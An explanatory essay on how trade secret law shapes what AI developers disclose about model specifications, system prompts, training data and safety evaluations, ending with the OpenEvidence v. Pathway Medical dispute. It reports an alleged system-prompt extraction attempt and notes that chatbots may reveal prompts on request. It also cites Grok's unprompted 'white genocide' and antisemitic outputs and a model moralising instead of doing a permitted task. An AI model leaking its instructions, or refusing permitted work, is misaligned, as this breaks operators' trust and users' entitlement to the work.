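# Trade secret protection and outside scrutiny of AI model specifications and evaluations

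## What is a trade secret, and what does an AI company keep as one?

A trade secret is information that a business keeps to itself and that is worth money because competitors do not have it. Recipes, customer lists and source code can all be trade secrets. The law lets the owner sue people who steal the information or break a duty to keep it secret. No office registers or examines trade secrets, and protection lasts as long as the secrecy does. AI companies rely heavily on this protection, and they can plausibly claim it for much of what outsiders would like to know about AI models, such as how developers instruct them and test them for danger.

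Suppose a company has paid biologists to write 300 questions that test whether its newest model can help someone make a biological weapon. It has published neither the questions nor the answer key. The company's own safety staff can see them. An outside evaluator, meaning a person or body that tests the model without working for the developer, might see them after signing a confidentiality agreement. A rival company or a journalist normally would not. How much of this comes from the law and how much from the company's own choice depends on what makes information a trade secret and what the law then forbids.

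### The three elements

An American owner of a trade secret can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) or under state law. Most states have modelled their laws on the *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1985), a template for state legislatures from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. European Union member states had to write *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) into national law by June 2018. All of these laws require the same three elements. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western United States, lists them: the information is actually secret, the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has economic value because it is secret.

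Whether information is secret depends on who in the trade knows it. The official comments to the uniform act give the example of a metal-casting method that is unknown to the public but well known to foundries, which is not a trade secret. Congress brought the federal definition into line in 2016. The notes to the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) show that the information once had to be unknown to "the public" and now has to be unknown to another person who could profit from it. Under European law, secrecy likewise depends on what is known in the circles that normally deal with that kind of information. So if every large AI developer already had the same 300 biology questions, none of them could hold the questions as a trade secret, even if few outsiders had read them. But if two companies independently develop the same test and both keep it secret, each can hold it as a trade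 secret.

A trade secret's value can be potential, and it can come from knowing what to avoid. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, long and expensive research that proves a process will not work qualifies, because a competitor would pay to avoid repeating it. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists such knowledge among the things an AI company can claim as trade secrets, along with system prompts, training data, research ideas and even the fact that the company has achieved a particular capability.

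The American and European texts differ slightly on what makes information valuable. Both American texts require the value to come from keeping the information from someone else who could profit by it. Under the recitals of the European Union's directive (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), information is valuable if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's technical potential, business interests or ability to compete. An embarrassing test result that no competitor could use fits this wording more easily than the American, although the directive's definition itself still requires commercial value that comes from secrecy.

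Courts have accepted ordinary secrecy measures, such as telling employees that something is secret, limiting access to those who need it and controlling who enters the plant. Whether a company has done enough is harder to judge for a product that millions of people use. In Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), the law professor Camilla Hrdy notes that courts give great weight to passwords, compiled code and restrictive terms of use. Some courts, though, have refused protection to software features that any user could plainly see without promising to keep them confidential.

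The DTSA also requires that the secret relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, which a commercial AI model does. The directive's recitals exclude trivial information and the skills that employees pick up in ordinary work. A deeper difference is that American law treats trade secrets as intellectual property, while European law grants no exclusive right in them (Kilic 2024, *Into Uncharted Waters*). In the negotiations over TRIPS, the 1995 world trade agreement on intellectual property, the United States wanted the text to recognise trade secrets as property, but the treaty refers only to "undisclosed information". Property status matters most when an American government orders disclosure, because the US Constitution requires compensation for property that the government takes.

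### Misappropriation and its remedies

Trade secret law prohibits misappropriation, which includes acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. Disclosing or using a secret without consent is also misappropriation if the person obtained it improperly or under a duty of confidence. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one. If an evaluator's employee sells the biology questions to a rival developer, the employee has breached a duty, and the rival is also liable if it knew or should have known where the questions came from.

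Hiring people who know a competitor's secrets is not enough to make a company liable for stealing them. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for the second time in June 2026, and this time did not allow xAI to amend its complaint. In the judge's view, asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft.

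An owner who wins under the DTSA can get damages and an injunction against further use or disclosure. The damages cover the owner's actual loss plus any gain to the wrongdoer not already counted in that loss, or the court can award a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice the damages, so a $10 million loss can cost the defendant $30 million plus legal fees. In extraordinary circumstances, a court can order officers to seize the material before the other side knows about the case. The owner must sue within three years of the date it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. European remedies include injunctions, damages and the recall or destruction of goods made with the secret, but according to its recitals, the directive does not aim to introduce punitive damages.

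Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. The ten-year offence requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner. An employee who publishes a worrying test result without intending anyone to profit therefore seems more at risk of a lawsuit than of prosecution. A separate immunity covers some confidential reports to officials.

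The owner of a trade secret cannot stop others from discovering the same information honestly. The DTSA's definition of improper means expressly excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering (working backwards from a product to how its maker produced it). This follows from the purposes of trade secret law, which the Supreme Court described in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974) as maintaining commercial ethics and encouraging invention. A rival that does its own work does not breach anyone's trust. The European directive's recitals add that an exclusive right would hinder innovation and competition.

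Companies can narrow this freedom by contract. The Rutgers Institute for Information Policy & Law's summary of Hrdy's research describes how developers such as OpenAI use terms of service to limit users' ability to reverse engineer their models. It remains unclear which ways of reverse engineering an AI model are lawful. In distillation, a company sends many queries to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* points out that a company can do this without breaching a server or stealing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

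### Publication, confidence and patents

Publishing a trade secret permanently ends its protection. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an owner who reveals a secret to the public, or to people with no duty to protect it, loses the property right in it. Mondaq's *ChatGPT Business Use May Cause Loss of Trade Secret Protections* quotes a 1985 appeals court ruling that even accidental disclosure has this effect. In the recent case *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff had used ChatGPT to create what she regarded as proprietary frameworks. The court dismissed her DTSA claims because she had voluntarily disclosed the material to OpenAI in the process, according to IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026).

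A leak can destroy a trade secret as completely as an announcement by its owner. The owner can still sue the leaker, but a court cannot make the information secret again. Under the European directive, an injunction has to end if the information has since become public through no fault of the defendant's.

By contrast, information disclosed under a duty of confidence can remain a trade secret. A manufacturer has to tell its employees, and often its licensees, how its process works. The Court in *Kewanee* recognised that the process stays secret so long as they have an express or implied obligation not to pass the information on. The company with the biology questions can therefore show them to an outside evaluator under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal specified information, without losing protection. Trade secret law on its own does not prevent outside testing, though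 it gives the company a legal claim against an evaluator who publishes the questions without permission. It also leaves a developer free to publish its own secrets whenever it likes, so withholding them is a decision about the value of secrecy.

Unlike a trade secret, a patent requires the inventor to publish a description full enough for a skilled person to make and use the invention. In return, the inventor gets the right to exclude everyone else, including independent inventors. The patent term was seventeen years when the Court decided *Kewanee* and is now twenty, as *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* notes.

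*Kewanee* illustrates what secrecy offers instead. Harshaw Chemical began research in 1949 into synthetic crystals for detecting radiation, and by 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow one 17 inches across. Former employees then formed or joined a competitor, Bicron, which started in August 1969 and had grown a 17-inch crystal by April 1970. The employees had signed agreements not to disclose what they learned, and the trial court barred them from using or revealing 20 of the 40 secrets that Harshaw claimed. If strangers had worked out the same processes independently, Harshaw would have had no case. The Court therefore compared patent law to a barrier and trade secret law to a sieve, as IPWatchdog's *Back When the Supreme Court Got It Right On IP* (2024) recalls.

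For much of AI, trade secret protection still looks better than a patent. Hrdy, in Written Description, lists the reasons: algorithms, weights and training data are easy to keep secret, a patent application can become public after 18 months, and a patent owner would struggle to detect a competitor's infringement. It is also uncertain how much of the technology qualifies for a patent.

### What AI companies hold

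Disputes over outside scrutiny mostly concern a few documents and data sets. A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave and resolve conflicting instructions. Some companies call theirs a constitution. A system prompt is the set of instructions that the developer, or a business building on the model, gives the model before the user's first message. Users usually do not see it. Training data is the text, images and other material the model learns from.

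An evaluation suite consists of the tasks, answers and scoring rules for testing a model, like the 300 biology questions with their answer key. Evaluation results are the scores and findings from the test. A company can release one without the other, for instance by reporting that its model answered 40% of the questions correctly without publishing the questions. A safety framework is a document describing how a developer assesses and manages severe risks from its models. Hattingh notes that most developers of the most advanced models had voluntarily adopted and published one before American states moved to require it.

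Measured against the three elements, these come out roughly as follows.

| Item | Secret? | Valuable because secret? | Reasonable measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model specification | Yes while internal; no once published | Arguable: detailed methods may help a rival, general principles probably would not | Easy while only staff and contractors with a duty of confidence see it |
| System prompt | Doubtful if users can get the model to repeat it | Possible, especially for a specialised product | Weak if simple prompting extracts it; terms of use help |
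| Training data | Strong for private data and for the selection and mix; weak for any single public web page | Strong | Strong, since users never need to see it |
| Evaluation suite | Strong if unpublished; none for public benchmarks | Often strong, given the cost of writing good tests | Strong, even after sharing under an NDA |
| Evaluation results | Yes until published | Mixed: a result that reveals a new capability or a dead end is worth more than a bare safety score | Strong while internal |
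| Safety framework | No for the published text; possible for details left out | Weak for general commitments, stronger for a novel testing procedure | Only for the unpublished details |

Training data can qualify as a trade secret under the rule that a collection can be secret even if its parts are not. The European definition covers information that is unknown "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", and both American definitions list compilations. xAI wants protection even for high-level information about its training data, and is fighting a California law that obliges developers to post such information. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) examines this challenge. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that a court has refused to block enforcement while the case proceeds.

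How much of an evaluation a company can fairly keep secret depends largely on how far it can describe the test without letting competitors copy it. Hattingh imagines a new and highly efficient testing procedure that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise alone. Its developer might have a fair claim to withhold any description of it, which would leave outsiders with the result but no way to judge it.

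All of these entries are estimates, because it usually becomes certain that something is a trade secret only if someone sues. Until then, Hattingh observes, a firm has an incentive to treat anything that might be a trade secret as one. Even a lawsuit may not settle the question. According to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models Amid Prompt-Injection, Model Extraction*, a prominent dispute over a medical AI company's system prompt left it open when the company dropped its trade secret claim.

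### Confidential or dangerous without being a trade secret

That same company kept its claim for breach of contract. Contract is a separate source of secrecy, and the uniform act does not displace it. The official comments distinguish the duty imposed by law to protect competitively significant secrets from a duty that a person takes on by agreement. An NDA can therefore cover information that would not qualify as a trade secret, such as a safety score of no use to any competitor. An evaluator that has promised not to publish the score has to keep the promise unless some other rule makes it unenforceable. However, a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, whereas a stranger who knowingly receives the information from them can also be liable under trade secret law.

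Danger is a separate reason to keep information secret. The answer key to the biology questions might help someone make a weapon, even if it had no value to competitors. The state transparency bills that Hattingh reviewed in 2025 let developers redact information whose release would threaten public safety, national security or cybersecurity, and listed trade secrets as an additional ground for redaction.

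A company can have both commercial and safety reasons to keep the same page of a test secret, but they concern different people. A competitor's biosecurity team is a commercial threat and probably not a physical one, while the safety concern is someone like a would-be poisoner with no business interests. Commercial value also fades as rivals catch up, whereas a working recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous after the company has retired the model it was testing. If a legislature ended all trade secret claims over evaluation suites after five years, the company would still have a good reason to keep that answer key secret.

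## Does trade secret protection make companies disclose less?

Developers are free to publish their own secrets, so if trade secret law reduces disclosure, it does so by making secrecy more valuable to them. Studies of ordinary American companies suggest that it does reduce disclosure of information competitors could use. However, it can also make a company more willing to show a secret to someone who has promised to keep it, and outside evaluators often see secrets on those terms.

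### Why protection could work in either direction

Investors tend to pay more for companies that disclose more, so a company with nothing to lose from disclosure should disclose everything. Hardly any company does, and *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* (Li, Lin and Zhang, 2018) tests one explanation, that some disclosures help competitors. Economists call this harm a proprietary cost. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a company facing such a cost can do best by disclosing only part of what it knows, and that it discloses less as the cost rises. Trade secret protection adds to the cost because a company that publishes a secret gives up the right to sue over it, and it gives up more when that right is stronger.

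Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, argues that trade secret law encourages disclosure, because without it companies would guard their secrets in other, more expensive ways. For example, du Pont sued over aerial photographs of a chemical plant it was building, whose exposed layout could reveal a secret process. In 1970 an appeals court held that taking the photographs was misappropriation, although no law prevented the flight or the photography. If the court had decided otherwise, du Pont might have had to put a temporary roof over the whole site.

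Companies that can't rely on the law to protect their secrets are also limited in whom they can work with. Lemley cites Robert Sherwood's study of businesses in Mexico and Brazil, where legal protection was weak. These businesses paid for walls and armed guards, hired relatives instead of strangers who would have done the job better, and hesitated to contract out production if the contractor would learn a secret process.

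Lemley's other argument rests on a paradox that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer cannot tell whether an idea is worth the price without hearing it, but after hearing it, the buyer no longer needs to pay. If the law imposes a duty of confidence on the buyer, the inventor can safely explain the idea before they agree on a price. An NDA could do the same, but people often refuse to sign one before they know what they would be promising not to use. Lemley says venture capitalists and Hollywood executives are notorious for this. Trade secret law can protect the inventor even without an NDA, because courts can infer a duty of confidence from the circumstances.

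The legal scholar Robert Bone doubts that trade secret law is needed, since contract and tort law already provide most of the same protection. He also argues that the secrecy it encourages slows innovation. Lemley replies that companies would keep more secret without the law. For AI evaluations, Bone's point about contracts seems fair but overstated. An evaluator is not trying to buy the test it examines and usually has little reason to refuse an NDA, so a contract already gives the developer much of the protection it wants. Trade secret law mainly adds protection against people who did not sign the contract.

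### A worked example

Lemley's examples all involve companies sharing information with employees, contractors or prospective buyers, not with the general public. Both theories could therefore be right, as a calculation with invented figures shows.

Suppose a developer has a new method of testing its models that is worth 100 to the company as long as competitors do not have it. Publishing the method would bring 70, perhaps in reputation and goodwill. If trade secret law is weak, the company has a 40% chance of losing the secret anyway, for instance when an employee leaves for a rival. Keeping the method secret is then worth 60 on average, so the company publishes. If stronger law cuts the chance of loss to 20%, keeping the secret is worth 80 on average, and the company does not publish.

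Now suppose the company could show the method to an outside evaluator. The evaluator's comments would be worth 5, but sharing carries a 10% risk of a leak. If the secret is counted at its full value of 100 and the law offers no remedy, the expected loss is 10, so the company refuses. If it could recover 60% of its loss in court, the expected loss falls to 4, so the company shares the method with the evaluator, even though stronger legal protection has made it less open with the public.

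With these figures, the law changes the decision to publish only if publishing is worth between 60 and 80 to the company. A company that would gain 90 publishes under either law, and one that would gain 30 publishes under neither. For the second company, stronger protection can only increase scrutiny, by making it worthwhile to give the evaluator access. The overall effect therefore depends on how many secrets are near the point where a change in the law would change the company's decision, which cannot be determined from theory. The calculation also leaves out any benefit to the public. If publication were worth a further 50 to users and researchers, the company would have no commercial reason to count it.

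### What happened when the law became stronger

Secrets are hard to count, but researchers can compare what companies disclosed before and after a change in the law. Fracking allows an unusually direct comparison because some American states require companies to tell regulators which ingredients they pump into each oil or gas well, except for ingredients they can justify as trade secrets. *Keeping Invention Confidential* (Cunningham and Kapacinskaite, 2025) uses these records to study the effect of the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) between 2014 and 2018. In states where protection had previously been weaker, the share of wells with at least one secret ingredient rose by 22 percentage points.

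Companies did not seem to be using these claims to hide toxic chemicals. They also used more secret ingredients that were new to them, a rise of one percentage point from a base of 0.1%, which suggests that some of the extra secrecy covered new recipes. Still, the study shows that stronger protection can lead companies to claim an exemption more often when they have to justify each claim to a regulator. It also gives Lemley some support, because the effect was larger where the companies supplying the fluids had less trust in the well operators they worked for, as one would expect if the law was replacing trust.

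Evidence from the wider economy is less direct. *Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets?* (Hussinger, 2026) followed 7,590 listed American companies from 2011 to 2023 and recorded whether their annual reports mentioned trade secrets. The Act took effect in every state at once, so Hussinger compared industries by how common such mentions already were. Among service companies, including software companies, the share mentioning trade secrets rose by about 23 percentage points more in an industry where every company had already mentioned them than in one where none had. Hussinger describes this as an increase of 21–23% for an average industry, but in the average industry only 21% of companies had already mentioned trade secrets, which implies a rise of about five points. Manufacturers showed no such overall increase, although more of those in industries that relied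 on trade secrets mentioned them for the first time.

A company that mentions trade secrets in its annual report may just be telling investors about a legal right that has become more valuable, without withholding anything new. Several researchers have used the inevitable disclosure doctrine to test whether trade secret protection reduces disclosure itself. The doctrine lets courts stop an employee from joining a competitor on the grounds that the employee would inevitably use the old employer's secrets there. It comes in several versions, and Dogan and Slater (2023) warn that the most extreme lets a court block a job based only on the threat of such use. State courts adopted the doctrine at different times, so researchers can compare companies in states that had just adopted it with similar companies elsewhere.

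Li and colleagues studied whether companies disclosed the names of their major customers. Their sample covered more than 28,000 firm-years (one company observed for one year) between 1994 and 2010, according to an article by Tan for Singapore Management University. Companies disclosed fewer customer names after their state adopted the doctrine. In the article, Zhang argues that rivals who can no longer learn a company's secrets by hiring its employees rely more on what it publishes, which makes publishing more harmful to the company. The effect was stronger in volatile industries and in those that new competitors could easily enter. It was also stronger among companies that depended less on outside finance, probably because they had less need to impress investors.

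Later work broadly agrees. Kim, Su and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Trade Secrets Law on Stock Price Synchronicity*, found that companies disclosed less about customers and products once their state recognised the doctrine, but voluntarily disclosed more of other kinds of information. *The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward‐looking financial information* found that managers also issued earnings forecasts more often and looked further ahead in them. These forecasts help investors value a company but give competitors little to copy.

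When companies withhold proprietary information, the other information they disclose instead does not seem to make up for it. Glaeser (2018), in *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, measured reliance on trade secrets from companies' annual reports and later lawsuits, and also used the fact that states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act at different times. Companies that came to rely more on secrecy disclosed less proprietary information and more of other kinds, but became less transparent overall. Callen, Fang and Zhang, in *Protection of proprietary information and financial reporting opacity*, likewise found that financial reporting became more opaque in states that adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine. If AI developers behaved the same way, stronger protection might lead them to publish longer safety reports that explain less about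 how they test their models.

Patents are another measure of disclosure, because a patent has to describe the invention. Ivan Png found in *Secrecy and Patents* that the Uniform Trade Secrets Act was associated with 38.6% fewer patents among manufacturers. *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, a 2018 study by Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, found that inventors innovated less after states introduced the inevitable disclosure doctrine, partly because employers replaced patents with secrecy. The DTSA does not appear to have had the same effect. Hussinger found no significant change in patent applications, and Cunningham and Kapacinskaite found little evidence that fracking companies replaced patents with secrecy.

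Stronger protection may also encourage companies to do more research, which gives them more to keep secret. In *Law and Innovation*, Png (2017) studied research spending between 1979 and 1998, as states were adopting the uniform act. The act was associated with 3.2% more research and development at the average pharmaceutical company and 3.1% more at the average maker of computers and office equipment. There was no significant change in industrial machinery or in soaps and cleaners. If a company would not have done the research without protection, the public loses nothing when it keeps the results secret. So a rise in the number of secrets is weaker evidence of harm than a fall in disclosure of what companies already know, such as who their customers are.

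### How far this applies to AI developers

None of these studies is about AI developers, and the findings on the inevitable disclosure doctrine are especially hard to apply to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, which rejects the doctrine. A California appeals court accepted it in November 1999, but the state's supreme court overruled the decision less than five months later, as the appendix to *Proprietary Knowledge Protection and Product Market Performance* records. The DTSA leaves states free to accept or reject the doctrine, according to Written Description's *Contigiani, Barankay & Hsu on the Innovation Costs of Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine* (2018). A Californian developer therefore has trouble stopping its researchers from joining a rival. By Zhang's reasoning, it should have less to lose from publishing, because competitors can already learn a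 good deal by hiring those researchers.

But the fracking study suggests that the DTSA itself might matter more in California than elsewhere. The law had a larger effect in states that were less willing to enforce non-compete clauses, and California enforces almost none. Companies have more use for a law against taking trade secrets when they can't prevent employees from leaving for competitors.

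Other features of the AI industry could also strengthen or weaken the effect. Li and colleagues found that it was stronger where there was more volatility and where new competitors were attracted, and both conditions apply to AI. But the effect was weaker among companies that depended on outside finance, and developers of the most advanced models need enormous amounts of outside money. It is hard to say which would matter more.

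The kind of information also matters. Li and colleagues chose customer names because these interest competitors more than anyone else, which makes it easier to isolate the competitive motive for secrecy. The mix of data used to train a model also interests competitors most. Users and regulators, however, also want to know how a model should behave, so a developer can gain their trust by publishing its model specification. A bare safety score gives competitors even less to copy than a specification does. I therefore expect trade secret law to affect disclosure of training data more than disclosure of specifications or safety scores.

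Researchers would also struggle to repeat these studies on the leading AI companies, because there are only a few and some have never operated under the older law. Anthropic, for example, was founded in 2021, five years after Congress passed the DTSA.

### Law, competition, liability and embarrassment

A company may be right that a document it withholds is a trade secret, but that does not explain why it withheld the document. Trade secret law is the cause only if the company would have published under weaker protection. In the worked example, the company that would gain 30 from publishing withholds the document under either law because of competition, so abolishing trade secret protection would not lead it to publish.

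Akamah concludes in *Strategic Non-disclosure of Major Customer Identity* that some companies also use competitive harm as an excuse to hide poor results. Researchers had generally attributed companies' reluctance to name their customers to fear of competitors. Akamah found that companies in industries with many privately owned firms were more likely to withhold the names. This tendency was stronger where the business with those customers was highly profitable, as one would expect if companies feared losing them to a rival. But it was also stronger where the business was highly unprofitable, and few rivals would want to take over such business.

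*Why Do Firms Hide Customer Identities?* suggests that some companies withhold customers' names to make fraud harder to detect. Companies withhold about 40% of customer identities, and those committing revenue fraud disclosed 26% fewer than before. *To tell or not to tell?* (2023) found that companies in China named fewer major customers after a reform exposed them to short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. This held after accounting for proprietary costs.

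Fear of legal liability can change what a company says without making it say less. In *Naughty Firms, Noisy Disclosure*, Bourveau, She and Žaldokas (2016) studied how American companies responded when illegal price-fixing became riskier. The companies published more detail about their customers, contracts and products, which may have helped them coordinate with competitors without an explicit agreement. They also became vaguer about the competition they faced, a subject of interest to antitrust regulators.

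Similar comparisons could help separate these motives in AI companies. To isolate the law's effect, a researcher would need a case where legal protection changed but competition stayed much the same. For instance, if a state began to demand stronger justification for trade secret claims, developers there might disclose more than developers elsewhere. If competition is the main reason for withholding information, a company should become more willing to publish a testing method once its rivals have developed something similar.

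A developer that withholds results to avoid embarrassment should publish the tests its model passes and withhold the ones it fails. Competition cannot explain that pattern if the methods behind both would be equally useful to a competitor. Concern about danger sometimes can, because a failed test for biological weapons may reveal what help the model gives, so the comparison works better for tests of something like flattery or political bias. Fear of liability is harder to distinguish from embarrassment, since a result that looks bad in a newspaper often looks bad in court too. Liability would be a more plausible explanation if a company stopped publishing a type of result soon after someone sued over it, or resumed once a law protected it from such suits.

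A company's treatment of outside evaluators is also evidence of why it keeps secrets. A company that fears only competitors should often be willing to show a secret to an evaluator that has signed an NDA and has no commercial interest in the secret. A refusal gives some reason to suspect another motive, but it isn't proof, since the company in the worked example refused only because a leak would have cost too much.

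## Why do some companies publish their model specifications and system prompts?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the documents that set out how their models should behave, and Anthropic and xAI also publish system prompts. Publishing brings these companies feedback and trust, and probably gives competitors little they could use. Most of what an outsider would need to check whether a model follows its specification remains private.

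### Who publishes what

OpenAI released the first version of its specification, the Model Spec, in 2024. In February 2025 it dedicated a new version to the public domain under the Creative Commons CC0 licence, which lets anyone, including a competitor, copy and adapt the text. The latest version dates from October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it centres on five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also dropped most of the rules on style.

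Anthropic calls its specification a constitution. It published a long new version in January 2026, also under CC0, and has posted the system prompts of its Claude apps since 2024. xAI began publishing the system prompts of its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after Grok started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt.

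A system prompt usually includes operational details, such as which tools the model can use, whereas developers write specifications mainly for human readers. Chan draws this distinction in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a 2026 post for the research organisation GovAI, and counts only OpenAI and Anthropic as having published a specification. Google DeepMind wrote rules of behaviour for an earlier chatbot, Sparrow, but Chan found it unclear whether they still apply to the company's models.

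| Developer | What it publishes | Date | Terms | Stated exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model Spec | First version 2024, latest October 2026 | Public domain (CC0) for the 2025 versions | Exact training methods, some internal policy distinctions |
| Anthropic | Constitution | New version January 2026 | Public domain (CC0) | Models for specialised uses |
| Anthropic | System prompts of the Claude apps | Since 2024 | Public documentation page | Products that other businesses build on Claude |
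| xAI | System prompts of Grok | Since May 2025 | Public repository | |
| Google | No current specification, by Chan's count | | | |
| Meta and the leading Chinese developers | No specification, by Chan's count | | | |

Meta has released the weights of some of its Llama models, while other developers guard theirs as trade secrets, as Hrdy notes in Written Description. People who have the weights can test the models as much as they like, but they cannot learn from the weights what Meta wanted the models to do.

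### What a developer gains and gives up

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several reasons for having a specification, but not all of them are reasons to publish it. For example, an internal document would give researchers, lawyers and product staff the shared vocabulary they need to discuss how a model should behave. Publishing the specification also lets outsiders criticize it, and OpenAI reports that it has made many changes in response. OpenAI also wants users to be able to tell whether a model's behavior is "a bug or a feature", which requires knowing what the company intended.

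A published specification may also help sell the model. Chan suggests that government clients may want evidence that a model is neutral, and that parents can use a specification to decide whether a model is suitable for their children. If customers come to expect specifications, other developers have a reason to publish theirs too. Similarly, Chan thinks Anthropic's decision to publish its safety framework probably led others to do the same.

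xAI had trust to repair. By publishing Grok's prompts, it let anyone who suspected the company of slanting the chatbot's answers read the instructions. This did not prevent another failure. In July 2025 Grok made frequent antisemitic comments, which Chan attributes to another unauthorised change to the system prompt. The risk framework that xAI issued that August still described no measures against such changes. Readers of a published prompt also have to trust that it is the one the product actually uses, unless the developer gives them some technical means of checking.

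In exchange, the developer gives up any trade secret in the text. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave up their copyright by choosing CC0, so a competitor can use the text without rewriting it.

Publishing also gives critics statements to quote against the developer. For example, OpenAI has promised never to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT. If someone discovered such a message, a plaintiff or regulator could cite the promise as evidence that OpenAI had misled its users. That argument would be harder to make against a company that had promised nothing. Chan worries that if developers have to demonstrate that their models follow the specification, they may write vaguer rules or leave out the difficult ones.

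### What outsiders can do with a specification

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a business plan for a tobacco company and gets a lecture about ethics. Without a published specification, the user can't know whether OpenAI intended this. OpenAI uses almost exactly this case as an example in its Model Spec, where the right response is to write the plan and the lecture is a violation. The user can therefore report the lecture as a defect, and an anti-smoking campaigner who dislikes the plan knows to challenge OpenAI's policy rather than how it trained the model.

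Publication also lets outsiders see and criticize changes to the policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor. In the earlier version, nobody could override the rule on controlling side effects, such as a model deleting a file while doing something else. Users can override it in the new version. Mowshowitz regretted this change and also objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give no guidance on hard cases.

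OpenAI has sought the public's views more directly by having people rank possible answers to sample prompts and comparing their rankings with the Model Spec. The participants did not review the document itself. OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to change the rules with the most authority, which matter most for safety.

Telling a defect from intended behaviour is harder than the tobacco example suggests, because OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. The gap may be wider after the October 2026 revision. OpenAI said its models did not yet fully reflect the new text and that it was exploring new ways to train them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. A user who sees a model break a rule may have found a defect or a rule that OpenAI has not yet trained the model to follow.

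### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

In February 2025, while Anthropic was posting its system prompts, OpenEvidence went to court to protect its own. The company, which runs a chatbot that answers doctors' clinical questions, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that Pathway's chief medical officer had registered with an invalid professional number and tried to get the chatbot to reveal its system prompt. In its complaint, quoted by JD Supra, OpenEvidence called such prompts "a proprietary and extremely valuable asset for any AI company".

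Pathway Medical asked the court to dismiss the case in June 2025. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) makes two main arguments against the trade secret claim. The first is that OpenEvidence had not identified its secret, because it had not shown the prompt to the court even under seal, and had described it only in general terms and with metaphors such as "brain" and "crown jewel". The second is that OpenEvidence had alleged only an attempt, and that Pathway could not have misappropriated anything because it had obtained nothing from a single 15-minute chat.

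Pathway noted in a footnote that Anthropic publishes its system prompts, and argued that OpenEvidence had given no reason why its own prompt deserved protection when others were public. This is a weak argument about secrecy, because publishing Anthropic's prompts cannot reveal what is in OpenEvidence's. It works better against the claim that system prompts are extremely valuable to any AI company.

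A broader defence would be that a system prompt cannot be a trade secret if any user can obtain it by asking. Pathway did not use this defence against the trade secret claim, and doing so would have been hard to square with its insistence that it had obtained nothing. Lawyers writing about the case still discussed the defence, because American law does not protect information that others can readily ascertain by proper means.

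In the Massachusetts chapter of *Trade Secrets 2026*, the lawyers Adam Gershenson and Audrey Pope compare system prompts with source code. A software company can sell a program and still keep its source code secret, because customers would struggle to reconstruct the code from the program. A system prompt is also meant to stay hidden, but a chatbot may repeat it to a user who asks. The owner would then have to show that asking was improper, most plausibly because the terms of use forbade it.

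Courts have not settled whether breaking terms of use counts as improper means of acquiring a trade secret. Law Bulletin Media (2025) cites *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel*, in which a federal court in California ruled in 2012 that breaking such terms does not make reverse engineering improper, although it may be a breach of contract. Beck Reed Riden points to *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 case more favourable to trade secret owners. The defendants had used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes from a public insurance website in four days. The appeals court held that this could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote.

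One short chat is very different from 43 million automated queries, so OpenEvidence would probably have had to rely heavily on its terms of use. Pathway argued that the terms were not a binding contract because people could use the website without clicking to accept them.

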